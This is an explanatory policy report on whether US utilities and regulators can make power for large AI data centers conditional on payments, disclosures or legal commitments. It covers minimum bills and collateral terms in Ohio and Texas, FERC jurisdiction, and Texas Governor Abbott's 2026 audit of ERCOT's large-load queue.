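# Making AI developers' electricity supply conditional on transparency, cost-sharing and liability waivers

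## What does it mean to make electricity conditional on an AI developer's conduct?

A large AI data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, and in most places a company needs the consent of an electric utility, a grid operator or a public regulator to get that much power. Making electricity conditional means giving that consent only in return for something, such as money, information or a promise about how the company will behave. Utilities and regulators already set many conditions, mostly to protect the grid and the other customers who pay for it. Whether they could also ask for commitments about the AI models trained in the data center depends on who may refuse a connection and on what grounds.

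Suppose a company wants 500 megawatts for a new AI campus. Wiseman and McHale's *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, a law review article on how US regulators handle very large customers, cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as 80,000 households. At that rate, the campus would use as much as 400,000 households. Running at full power all year, it would consume about 4.4 terawatt-hours.

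### From application to energization

The company normally starts with the local utility. In most US states the law gives one utility a monopoly on delivering power within a set territory, and in exchange the utility must serve every paying customer there. This duty to serve means it cannot turn the company away simply because it dislikes the project, but it can send back an application that is incomplete or lacks the fee, deposit or evidence of readiness that its tariff requires. A tariff is the utility's published prices and terms, which bind both sides once a regulator approves them.

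Screening at this stage matters because many applicants will never build. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's queue of large customers seeking connections stood at 438 gigawatts in June 2026, equal to nearly 900 campuses of 500 megawatts each. Data centers made up almost 90 percent of it. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, tries to discourage speculation with a $10,000 non-refundable application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Texas has been more lenient. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's utility commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March.

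Next, engineers model how 500 megawatts of new demand would affect nearby lines, voltages and equipment, then work out what the utility must build and what it would cost. These studies can lead to a partial offer. Under the California tariffs that FERC reviewed, which cover wholesale customers, a transmission owner that can carry only part of the requested power must offer that part in the meantime.

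PJM runs the transmission system across all or part of 13 states, and its independent market monitor asked FERC to declare that PJM may deny service to large loads it cannot reliably supply. Consumer advocates from five jurisdictions agreed, arguing that PJM's review of new connections is little more than a formality without that power. Power producers and data center representatives answered that the monitor had not shown any failure to meet reliability standards, and two environmental groups objected that the request was vague and would intrude on state authority. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), reasoning that the standards require PJM to identify shortfalls in generating capacity but not to fix them. The decision rested on the monitor's failure to meet its burden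 of proof, so it does not settle whether FERC would let PJM refuse large loads if PJM itself proposed and justified that power.

PJM proposed a milder condition, under which it would curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation by ordering them to cut their use when supplies ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that the curtailment terms intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November PJM had made a new proposal to study large loads and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

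If the studies find that the site can be supplied, the company signs an agreement that fixes its share of the costs and the rules for operating the site. Most conditions are set at this stage. The state commission that regulates utilities must approve the tariff on which the agreement is based or, for some very large customers, a special contract. It can reject rates that are not "just and reasonable", or terms that treat one group of customers differently without justification. In August 2025, for example, the Louisiana commission approved the utility Entergy's plan to supply a $10 billion data center for Meta.

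Construction requires further approvals. State and local authorities decide where the data center may be built, and they can refuse on land-use grounds. The utility commission also reviews the lines and power plants that the utility wants to build, because the utility's other customers may end up paying for them. Wiseman and McHale explain that a commission estimates the total revenue a utility needs, which is its operating costs plus an approved return on its investments, and divides it by the kilowatt-hours it expects the utility to sell. A 500-megawatt customer raises both the revenue needed and the expected sales. It may lower everyone's rate if it stays for decades, because fixed costs are spread over more sales, but if it leaves early, the remaining customers can be left paying for equipment they never needed.

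The last step is energization, when the utility switches on the supply. The utility can withhold power if the site lacks equipment that the agreement requires. The Southwest Power Pool requires a large load to send live data on its consumption, to let the transmission operator disconnect it remotely, and to change its demand by no more than 20 megawatts a minute unless told otherwise. At that rate, the imagined campus would need at least 25 minutes to go from zero to full power. In July 2026 the Texas commission approved "ride-through" rules for data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Such rules require a site to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency, because the sudden loss of several large sites could destabilize the grid.

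A utility has less freedom to cut off a customer once service has begun. States regulate the terms of service, including the notice a utility must give before it disconnects a customer for not paying. A government therefore has the most bargaining power before the developer and the utility sign a contract.

### Which government decides

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, FERC regulates the transmission of electricity between states and wholesale sales, in which one company sells power to another for resale. States regulate retail sales to the final customer, along with power plants and local distribution lines. A data center is usually a retail customer. Its utility buys power wholesale and requests transmission service on its behalf, so many of FERC's rules affect the data center only through the utility.

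In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked FERC to consider standard federal procedures for connecting large loads, and state regulators objected. FERC responded more narrowly in June 2026. In an order to PJM, FERC (2026) claimed exclusive authority over how transmission companies study requests to serve large loads. It suggested application fees, financial commitments that grow as a project advances, and a duty to disclose duplicate requests. It confirmed that states still control the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell to retail customers, and where large loads may be built. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC sent such orders only to the six regional grid operators under its authority and declined to assert any new jurisdiction over the interconnection of large loads.

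In Texas, the state utility commission can set terms that elsewhere would require federal and state regulators to act separately. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, runs a grid that lies entirely within Texas and is not synchronized with neighboring grids, so FERC has no authority over wholesale sales there.

Who approves a utility's rates also depends on who owns it. A state commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities. A city or another public body owns a publicly owned utility, and in most states its own council or elected board sets the rates. Despite the name, the Federal Power Act's definition of a "public utility" excludes these government-owned systems. In its California order, FERC acknowledged that some of the transmission owners it had named fall outside its jurisdiction over public utilities, and offered to drop any of those that asked. A city with its own utility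 may therefore need fewer outside approvals to impose a new condition, although state law and the Constitution still bind it.

### What a condition can ask for

A utility or government might make three kinds of demands: payment, disclosure and legal commitments. Payment covers fees, deposits and shares of construction costs. Disclosure means giving information to the utility, a regulator or the public. A legal commitment is a promise to do something, not to do something, or to give up a right.

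Each of these can concern the grid or something else entirely. The examples in the right-hand column below are hypothetical.

| | Tied to the grid | Not tied to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Study deposits; the cost of new lines and substations | A contribution to a fund for AI safety research |
| Disclosure | Duplicate requests, expected load, backup generators | Which models the site trains and how the developer tests them |
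| Legal commitment | Accepting remote disconnection or curtailment | Giving up a legal defense against people whom a model harms |

How easily a condition can be defended legally depends in large part on which column it falls in. A regulator can justify a grid-related condition by pointing to the cost or danger the customer creates for the grid. The regulator needs some other source of authority to impose a condition about model safety or liability, and would face stronger objections under utility law and the Constitution.

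Some demands relate only partly to electricity service. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data center request in the state's grid connection queue. Projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could be denied access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Ownership and finances matter to the grid because a company without money may abandon a project after the utility has started building for it. Water use and community effects have a much weaker connection to electricity service.

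Questions about computing could concern either the electrical load or the developer's conduct. Some large loads run around the clock and others do not, depending on the task, so a grid planner has a reason to ask whether a site will train models or answer users' requests. Knowing whether a model passed a safety test would not help the planner predict the load.

### From governing chips to governing power

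The idea of regulating AI through its physical inputs began with computer chips. Researchers call this compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for it, and credited T. Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to point out its importance. The paper argued that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects. They are detectable, because training a leading model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable, because a government or supplier can withhold them. They are also quantifiable, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources toward beneficial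 uses, and enforce rules.

Electricity shares some of these properties, especially detectability. A request for 500 megawatts reveals a project before the computers are running. Power is also easy to measure, but a meter cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, and as chips improve, the same number of megawatt-hours supports more computation.

Access to electricity is harder to deny than access to chips. A utility can physically withhold power, but its duty to serve restricts when it may do so, and a company can build its own generators. Electricity also lacks the concentrated supply chain that chips have. Few firms can make advanced chips, while many can generate electricity, and a utility's local monopoly ends at the edge of its territory. But a chip seller gives up much of its leverage at the sale, whereas a data center needs electricity every hour it operates, so an obligation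 written into its service agreement can last as long as the service does.

Sastry and colleagues also set out the weaknesses of their own proposal. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, some dangerous models need little of it, and companies may evade controls or leak commercial secrets while complying with them. They advised leaving small-scale computing and non-AI computing alone. A size threshold on power connections would exempt small-scale computing but not large non-AI computing. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. A steel mill could also meet that definition, so a condition aimed at AI would need an additional test of what the computers are used for.

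### The company that signs and the company that trains

Often at least two companies are involved, rather than the single applicant assumed so far. The data center operator runs the building and contracts for its power, while the AI developer trains or deploys the models, sometimes as the operator's tenant. In Louisiana, though, Meta is both the AI developer and the company for which Entergy is arranging supply. When the developer is a tenant, the operator may know little about the developer's models and have no control over how they are tested.

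Grid-related conditions work well under this arrangement, because the operator controls the wiring, the backup generators and the total load. A promise about model safety works less well, because the developer would have to sign it directly, or the operator would have to write it into the lease and enforce it. Even then, the promise might cover only the work done at that site, while the developer trained other models elsewhere. If several tenants share the building, cutting its power because one of them broke a promise would also shut down the others.

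## What must data centers already agree to pay before they get power?

Utilities and regulators set payment terms for data centers mainly to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. A household and a data center often buy from the same utility, which buys from a regional power market shared with many other buyers. One customer's costs can reach another through the utility or the market.

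### How one customer's costs reach other bills

After a commission decides how much revenue a utility may collect, it divides the total among customer classes, usually residential, commercial and industrial. Under a principle called cost causation, each class should pay roughly what the utility spends on serving it. Nobody can calculate this amount exactly, because a single transmission line serves many kinds of customer and experts disagree about how to split its cost. Martin and Peskoe (2025) reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates in *Extracting Profits from the Public* and doubted utilities' assurances that other customers won't bear data centers' costs.

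The usual formulas for dividing transmission costs are based on the assumption that everyone benefits when the grid expands, which made sense when demand came from new homes and businesses scattered across a utility's territory. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the retirement of power plants and the growth of data centers, mostly in Virginia. It assigned about half of the cost to Virginia's utilities and about 10 percent, or $500 million, to Maryland's. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities charge an average of 66 percent of their transmission costs to residential customers. If that average holds for these projects, Maryland households will pay about $330 million for lines that growth in another state helped to make necessary. Those households will benefit too, because new lines make the whole grid more reliable, but PJM considers those benefits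 only when it divides costs among utilities. Each state uses its own formula to divide a utility's share among its customers.

In 2024 Virginia's largest utility asked to build $23 million of infrastructure for one large data center. The state commission's staff found that without this customer, the utility would probably not need the project yet. Under the existing tariff, residential customers would pay about half of the cost, and other existing customers would pay the rest.

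Prices that a utility negotiates with one customer are harder to check. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 cases about these special contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved them in short orders with little analysis. Utilities ask to keep the terms confidential, and few outsiders take part in the proceedings. If the price doesn't cover the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the difference from its other customers in its next rate case. Documents from an antitrust suit showed that Duke Energy planned to do this after giving one large customer a $325 million discount. The suit concerned sales to small non-profit utilities, but a utility competing for data centers has a similar incentive.

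Regulators can review contracts more closely, as Kentucky's commission does. It allows a discount only when the utility has spare generating capacity, and for no more than five years. The commission rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it did not find the utility's cost projections credible.

A data center can also reduce its share of fixed costs by using less power for a few hours a year. Many large customers pay a demand charge based on how much power they draw when the region's demand peaks. If a data center predicts the peak and switches to its own generators, its charge falls sharply and other customers make up the difference. The system as a whole saves money only if the utility knew the data center would cut back and built less as a result.

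Costs also spread through the wholesale market, so a data center could pay for every wire and substation it uses and still raise other customers' bills. When demand grows faster than supply, prices rise for every utility that buys there, and state commissions must let utilities pass federally regulated costs on to their customers. Commissions could assign the increase to data centers, but they rarely do. Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid* cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that wholesale prices could rise by as much as 50 percent, with data center demand expected to double in five years.

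Martin and Peskoe show that utilities have the means and the motive to shift data centers' costs onto households, but the total shifted is unknown because the contracts are confidential. They accept that a data center could also overpay under a special contract, though they think utilities would struggle to attract customers that way.

### The terms that protect other customers

Utilities have developed terms for customers that arrive late, use less power than they asked for, or leave early. The imagined 500-megawatt campus can show how these terms work.

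With an **upfront payment**, the company pays to build its own lines and substation, so their cost never enters other customers' rates. This is easier to arrange for equipment at the site than for upgrades to the wider network. In December 2024 FERC approved a contract under which a data center would pay at once for its connection but not for upgrades to existing transmission lines. The utility, AES, planned to include the upgrades in general transmission rates and recover the money from the data center later through a separate state tariff. Ohio's consumer advocate called the wording that protected other customers "unacceptably ambiguous", but FERC considered the objection premature.

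A **minimum bill** protects the utility when it recovers costs over many years. Suppose the campus contracts for 500 megawatts at $15 per kilowatt per month, with an 85 percent minimum. It must then pay for at least 425,000 kilowatts each month, even if it uses less. That comes to $6.375 million a month, or $76.5 million a year, not including the electricity itself.

| Highest demand the campus reaches | Yearly charge with no minimum | Yearly charge with an 85% minimum |
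|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | $0 | $76.5 million |
| 200 MW | $36 million | $76.5 million |
| 425 MW | $76.5 million | $76.5 million |
| 500 MW | $90 million | $90 million |

The minimum doesn't change what a company pays if it builds what it said it would, but a company that reserved 500 megawatts to hold its place in line and then used only 200 would pay more than twice as much as it would without the minimum.

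A minimum bill protects a utility only if the customer can pay it, and the customer may be a company that the developer set up for a single site and that owns little else. Utilities therefore ask for **collateral**, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee, which they can draw on if the customer stops paying.

Utilities recover the cost of lines and power plants over decades, so they also want a **long contract** and an **exit fee** for customers that leave before it ends. If the campus closed three years early and the fee equaled the remaining minimum payments, it would owe $229.5 million.

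A **separate customer class** puts data centers, or all customers above a certain size, under their own tariff. Regulators can then see what it costs to serve the group and how different ways of dividing the utility's expenses would affect other customers. Martin and Peskoe recommend that commissions stop approving special contracts for data centers and use standard tariffs instead, because tariffs are reviewed in open proceedings.

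### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio combined most of these terms in one tariff. The utility had reported customer interest in 30 gigawatts of new data centers in its territory, while demand across the entire multi-state system of its parent company, American Electric Power, peaks at 35 gigawatts. AEP Ohio proposed that each new data center commit, before receiving service, to pay for ten years 90 percent of the costs associated with its maximum demand.

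The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a revised tariff in July 2025. Under it, new data centers larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the site builds up to its full load. A data center must also prove that it can afford the commitment and pay an exit fee if it cancels.

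AEP Ohio later reported that requests had fallen from 30 gigawatts to about 13. For the imagined campus, a 12-year minimum would total as much as $918 million, though a gradual start would lower it. Few companies would commit to that much just to hold a place in line, so the drop probably reflects the loss of speculative and duplicate requests. Some real projects may also have moved to other utilities, but the total doesn't show how many.

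Neighboring utilities pointed out that the proposal would not protect their customers if AEP Ohio built lines for data centers that never appeared. PJM spreads part of the cost of new regional lines among its member utilities according to how much electricity each one's customers use. Total costs would rise but AEP's share of them would not, so customers elsewhere would pay more, and a contract between AEP Ohio and its own customers cannot prevent that.

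### The companies' objections

AEP told the Ohio commission that data centers needed a separate customer class because they are unusually large, individually and collectively, their long-term electricity use is uncertain, and they employ few people. The companies answered that AEP had given no good reason to single them out, and that a data center costs no more to serve than any other large customer that runs around the clock. Size and uncertainty do affect the risk that a utility builds too much, but employing few people doesn't affect what a connection costs and seems more like a reason to withhold a subsidy.

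In August 2024, FERC had rejected an argument like AEP's. A utility wanted to put large cryptocurrency operations in a separate customer class, with higher upfront commitments and longer terms, because they could easily move and leave it with unused equipment. FERC found too little evidence that they posed a greater risk "than other loads of similar size", but left open whether it would approve such a class if it saw better evidence.

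Lawmakers and utilities can avoid much of this dispute by defining a customer class by size. Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP subsidiary, proposed special terms for every new customer of at least 150 megawatts, a threshold that in practice only data centers would meet. Such a rule treats a steel mill and a data center of the same size alike, which helps defend it against a charge of undue discrimination, meaning different treatment without a reason that utility law accepts.

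The parties in the Indiana case also disagreed about who should bear the risk of new power plants. The utility expected data centers to raise its peak demand from 2,800 to 7,000 megawatts, and its estimates suggested it might spend as much as $17 billion on plants to meet that demand. It wanted new data centers to commit to paying 90 percent of the cost of their capacity for 20 years. Data center companies objected that the utility's shareholders would earn a regulated profit while customers carried the risk. Amazon suggested that the utility buy power through short-term contracts or from PJM's market instead of building its own plants.

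Consumer advocates thought the proposed terms were too weak. They wanted the utility to build or buy power for data centers separately and charge them the full cost. Amazon had a fair point about incentives, since a utility earns a return on the plants it builds and little or nothing on the power it buys. But buying more from PJM's market would increase demand and raise prices there for everyone. Martin and Peskoe partly agree with the companies. They would let data centers buy from competing suppliers. If a plant then turned out to be unnecessary, the data center and its supplier would bear the loss instead of the utility's other customers.

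Companies have also repeatedly warned regulators that they might invest elsewhere if the terms are unfavorable. That warning becomes less persuasive as similar terms spread. By April 2026, more than 30 states had proposed or adopted extra charges or other special terms for very large customers, according to Grist.

### Texas

Texas put many of these terms into a statute. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires the state's utility commission to write connection standards that support business development while limiting the risk of unused infrastructure. The standards apply to any customer, data center or not, whose new or expanded connection would bring the load at one site above 75 megawatts, a threshold the commission may lower.

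A customer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site. It must also make a financial commitment to the transmission lines it needs, for example by posting security for each megawatt. The utility returns the security, minus anything the customer owes, as the customer meets its schedule and keeps operating. It does the same if the customer withdraws or another customer takes over the capacity.

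The law requires customers to disclose information relevant to the grid, but not what they will use their computers for. A customer must tell the utility if it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to delay or drop this one, although it may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details. The utility can share information about duplicate requests only with the commission and ERCOT, and both must keep it confidential. The customer must also describe any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand.

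The law also provides for curtailment in several ways:

- In an emergency, once ERCOT has used almost all of the services it can buy on the market, it may have a utility order large customers to run their backup generators or cut their demand.
- Most customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when ERCOT orders blackouts.
- Customers of at least 75 megawatts can bid to be paid for reducing demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Those that already cut back when wholesale prices rise cannot take part.

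Texas has since added a voluntary option. Under a process approved in June 2026, a large customer can connect to the grid by agreeing to let ERCOT reduce its power when nearby transmission lines are overloaded, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

Senate Bill 6 also ordered a review of how Texas charges for transmission. The state had based those charges on demand at four peak moments, so a large customer could lower its share by using less power at those moments. The commission had to consider whether other methods, such as counting more peaks or measuring demand over longer periods, would divide the costs more fairly.

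Governor Greg Abbott then went further and told the commission to make data centers fully fund the electric infrastructure needed to serve them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's June 10 press release, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans From Data Center* (2026). He also told the commission to start reducing households' transmission costs by July 31, and he promised to work with the legislature to write these protections into law. The commission still had to turn the directive into rules that data centers must follow.

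A proposal that the commission published on July 24 would have partly done this. Masum (2026), in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, explains that each customer would have a minimum bill, based on the amount of power it contracted for, for at least 20 years from when the power was ready. The customer would also pay cash for the wires and substation work that connect it. If it withdrew, the utility would deduct what it had already spent from the customer's deposit, return a fifth of the remainder, and use the rest to hold down transmission rates. But the proposal did not settle who would pay for upgrades that a data center required deeper in the grid, and the governor's phrase "fully fund" could be read to include those upgrades.

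The connection rules that the commission adopted on September 18 are less strict than its drafts. The commission dropped a non-refundable fee, which Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) puts at $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for the imagined campus. The flat study fee is now $100,000, the lowest that Senate Bill 6 allows. If a project does not take up its capacity, the utility now returns whatever security is left after unpaid bills. Under the March draft, it would have returned only 20 percent.

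The commission also gave customers more time to use reserved power. A utility must report unused capacity to ERCOT once a customer is 24 months behind its schedule for switching on, up from six months in the draft. The extra time helps real projects that run into construction delays, but it also lets idle ones hold capacity that others could use. Texas adopted these terms while new data center connections were on hold for the governor's audit of the queue.

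### Florida's law and the White House pledge

Florida's Senate Bill 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May 2026, covers customers that expect a monthly peak of 50 megawatts or more, compared with a 75-megawatt threshold in Texas. Williams (2026) reports in *DeSantis signs bill aimed at regulating Florida data centers* that utilities must make these customers pay their own service costs and keep those costs from reaching other customers. Florida regulators will still have to decide which costs are a data center's own. This will be difficult for shared transmission lines, which caused disputes in Ohio and Texas.

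Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and other companies had already made a similar promise voluntarily on March 4, 2026, when they signed the "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. They agreed to secure their own power for data centers, to pay for the power lines and other infrastructure that utilities must build to deliver it, and to hire locally. As written, the pledge could also ease pressure on wholesale prices, which Ohio's minimum bill does not address. This would happen if the companies bring new power plants online, because they would then add supply as well as demand. Buying power from existing plants would help much less.

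AEP Ohio can bill a customer for capacity it does not use, and a utility that holds collateral can draw on that collateral if the customer breaks its commitments. By contrast, Grist reports that the White House created no oversight mechanism for the pledge, and that consumer and environmental advocates called it "meaningless" and "unenforceable".

A company can make such a promise binding by putting it in a contract with a utility. In Minnesota, Google agreed with Xcel Energy to bring 1,900 megawatts of clean energy onto the grid and to pay for the upgrades its data centers need. Meta's agreement with Entergy in Louisiana helps fund seven gas plants and more than 200 miles of transmission lines.

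The Searchlight Institute, a policy think tank, wants to replace these separate deals with a national approach. Large data center companies would pay into a fund for expanding the grid in exchange for faster connections. A utility's ordinary charges are supposed to reflect the cost of serving the customer. Under this plan, companies would also pay for speed, and the money could go to parts of the grid that their data centers never use.

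## Can a connection be withheld until a company discloses information?

Utilities send back incomplete applications because engineers cannot study a project without enough information about it. Since August 2026, Texas has gone further by no longer approving power for large data centers while it asks their developers about water, tax breaks, neighbors and owners as well as electricity. Officials began withholding approval after most companies ignored two surveys that carried little or no penalty for not responding.

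### Two surveys, few answers

The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, runs the older survey. The board has asked data centers about their water use since 2023, and the law requires them to answer. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a third answered in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025. Ignoring the survey is a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $500. Only local district attorneys can prosecute, not the board, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. By August 26, 2026, about 100 of the 341 data centers on the board's list had answered the latest round.

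The Public Utility Commission ran the second survey with the water board in the spring of 2026, to meet a requirement in the state budget. The survey was voluntary and asked about power as well as water. The commission notified 377 companies, and only 28, about 7 percent, had responded by June, The Texas Tribune reports. Those companies answered for 92 facilities. *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026) gives a higher response rate, just under a third of the state's 341 data centers, but it is based on the data centers on the water board's list rather than the companies the commission contacted.

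The commission reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended up with answers from 155 facilities, about three-quarters of them data centers. Many answers were incomplete. Only 81 facilities reported how much water they took in, and the commission could compare cooling systems at just 57.

Texas has no complete list of data center operators, so officials could not tell whether a company that didn't answer the survey had ignored it or never received it. The commission's executive director told senators that many operators also worried about confidentiality. At the same hearing, senators discussed refusing to connect a data center to the water supply until it answered, an idea the governor had already applied to electricity.

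### The governor's order

On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott wrote to the heads of the commission and ERCOT, telling them to audit every data center in the connection process before any more could move forward and to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply (Abbott, 2026). He cited the unanswered survey and said that not answering it was a failure to comply with the law, although commission officials had told legislators in June that the survey was not mandatory.

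The order requires each project to disclose five kinds of information:

- **Public money:** state and local tax incentives, grants and other financial help that the project receives or expects.
- **Power:** projected annual and peak electricity use, and any progress toward on-site generation or other ways to take less from the grid.
- **Water:** projected annual and peak use, sources of supply, and the type of cooling.
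- **Effects on neighbors:** measures to deal with noise, light, traffic and emergencies, and the distance between buildings and property lines.
- **Ownership:** who owns the project and who holds a controlling interest in it.

None of these questions is about AI models. A developer can answer them all without revealing what models will be trained at a site, what those models can do or how anyone tests them.

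Abbott cited 474 gigawatts of connection requests, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The total was up from 438 gigawatts in June, and about 90 percent still came from data centers. On August 14 ERCOT said the audit would cover only 250 to 300 projects, with a combined demand of about 200 gigawatts, out of more than 1,800 in the queue (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

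Those projects were in "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first attempt to study large loads as a group instead of one at a time. ERCOT had always planned to check whether they met the entry requirements, but only after sorting them into categories. The governor's order moved the check before the sorting and added the questions about water, neighbors and public money.

### What a developer loses by staying silent

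ERCOT split the work into two reviews, and ERCOT (2026) described the consequences of each to the commission on August 20.

| | Eligibility verification | Community impact review |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Large loads of at least 75 MW in Batch Zero that have not yet switched on | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines of at least 25 MW that have not yet switched on |
| What ERCOT asks for | Proof that the project is real and meets the entry requirements | The information listed in the governor's letter |
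| Stated consequence of not answering | Disqualification from Batch Zero | ERCOT names the project in a confidential report |

ERCOT's plan therefore attaches the weaker penalty to the questions that reach furthest beyond the grid, so a developer that reads it literally has much less reason to answer them than the first set. The commission could still be stricter. Abbott ordered denial for any project that fails to comply with the audit, and the law firm Gibson Dunn expects answers to both reviews to be mandatory, according to its client briefing *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

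Data centers between 25 and 75 megawatts risk even less by not answering, because ERCOT's pause does not apply to them and they can keep connecting through their local utilities. In April ERCOT counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size, with a combined demand of about 8,800 megawatts.

The eligibility verification is much more demanding. Developers had already sworn to many facts about their projects, and ERCOT can now ask for documents that support those statements. For the imagined 500-megawatt campus, these documents might include a deed or lease for the land, purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, a signed construction contract and a letter of credit. ERCOT can also inspect sites that are due to switch on before April 2027.

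One of these requirements may bring ERCOT close to identifying the AI developer. Some projects must confirm who will use the power, and a project developer that will not use it itself may have to produce a binding contract with the company that will. But that company could be a data center operator with AI companies as tenants.

If ERCOT finds an inconsistency, it must tell the developer and give it a reasonable chance to explain. If the project fails, ERCOT drops it from Batch Zero. The project then has to wait for a later round of studies, but it is not banned from the Texas grid. For a company with billions of dollars in chips on order, that delay would cost far more than a $500 fine.

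### Keeping projects moving during the audit

A total freeze would have held up companies that were ready to cooperate, so on August 20 the commission let ERCOT relax some of its own deadlines. ERCOT could sort projects into provisional categories and include the most advanced ones in its quarterly stability assessments, which test whether the grid will remain stable as new customers and generators come online. ERCOT expected to include six large loads in the August assessment, and 17 more might qualify in November. These projects would still have to pass the audit before switching on.

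Another 17 projects needed only ERCOT's final approval to switch on, which ERCOT withheld. Together they would eventually draw about 6,600 megawatts. These developers are under the most pressure to answer, because they have probably spent heavily on their sites. They also have the strongest complaint about fairness, because Texas added the new questions after they had met almost all its earlier requirements. ERCOT could still approve large customers that were neither data centers nor cryptocurrency mines.

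The audit also delays grid planning. ERCOT had promised the results of its Batch Zero study by April 9, 2027, but its general counsel told the commission that it would miss that date, according to Utility Dive. The long-term demand forecast, which ERCOT uses to plan for reliability, is late too. Including a project in that forecast affects which lines utilities build. The forecast should be more accurate, though, once ERCOT has removed projects that were never likely to be built.

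ERCOT sent the provisional classifications to utilities on September 3 (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). It planned to question more than 400 data centers in all (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026), and published the community impact questions on September 18 (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026).

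ERCOT is scheduled to file both reports on December 10, a week before the commission meets to consider them. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many developers answered or whether any lost a place in Batch Zero for not answering. Even afterward, they may not learn which companies ignored the community questions, because ERCOT plans to identify those projects only in the confidential version.

Within a week of the order, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had responded by publicly committing to Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). That looks like a sharp change from the spring, when 28 of 377 companies answered the commission, though a public commitment is easier to make than a detailed filing. Jim Henson, director of the Texas Politics Project, told The Texas Tribune that the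 moves by Abbott and the companies were "performative on everybody's part".

The audit also covers only projects that still need ERCOT's permission. It does not cover existing data centers, which also ignored the surveys but already have power, or sites that generate their own power without connecting to the grid.

### What force does a governor's letter have?

Governor Abbott's letter could persuade the agencies to act, but it did not have the force of a statute, so ERCOT still sought the commission's permission to miss a deadline. ERCOT's planning rules, which the commission had approved in June, required it to classify the Batch Zero projects by August 7. ERCOT announced that because of the letter it would not meet that deadline, and that it would ask the commission for an exception. The commission then granted one.

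The governor appoints the commissioners, so a public order from the governor has great practical influence on them, but the commission's legal powers still come from the legislature. Most of the eligibility check has a solid legal basis. Verification was already part of Batch Zero, according to Gibson Dunn, and Senate Bill 6 already required developers to disclose duplicate requests and backup generators.

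The community questions have less legal support. Senate Bill 6 concerns the effect of large loads on the grid, so the commission has little basis for refusing a project over its noise controls or tax breaks. Texas law also generally requires an agency to give notice and take public comment before adopting a rule that applies to everyone. A developer refused a connection for ignoring the community questions could argue that the commission had enforced a rule it never properly adopted.

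Such a developer might not get to court quickly. ERCOT sends companies that dispute their exclusion from Batch Zero to its own dispute process. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court held in *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* that ERCOT has sovereign immunity and that the commission has exclusive jurisdiction over claims like those in that case. A developer whose financing depends on a connection date may find it cheaper to answer the questions than to challenge Texas's authority to ask them.

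The agencies have asked for clearer powers. In June, Abbott told them to identify "statutory limitations" on what they could do, according to the letter from the Office of the Texas Governor. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, replied in July that lawmakers should require data centers and other large customers to register with the state, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Registration would give officials the contact list they lacked and could cover sites already running.

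Sid Miller, Texas's elected agriculture commissioner, welcomed the scrutiny but called Governor Abbott's order "all hat and no cattle" without legislation. Abbott plans to ask the legislature to require reports on electricity and water use, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). The legislature's next regular session is in January 2027.

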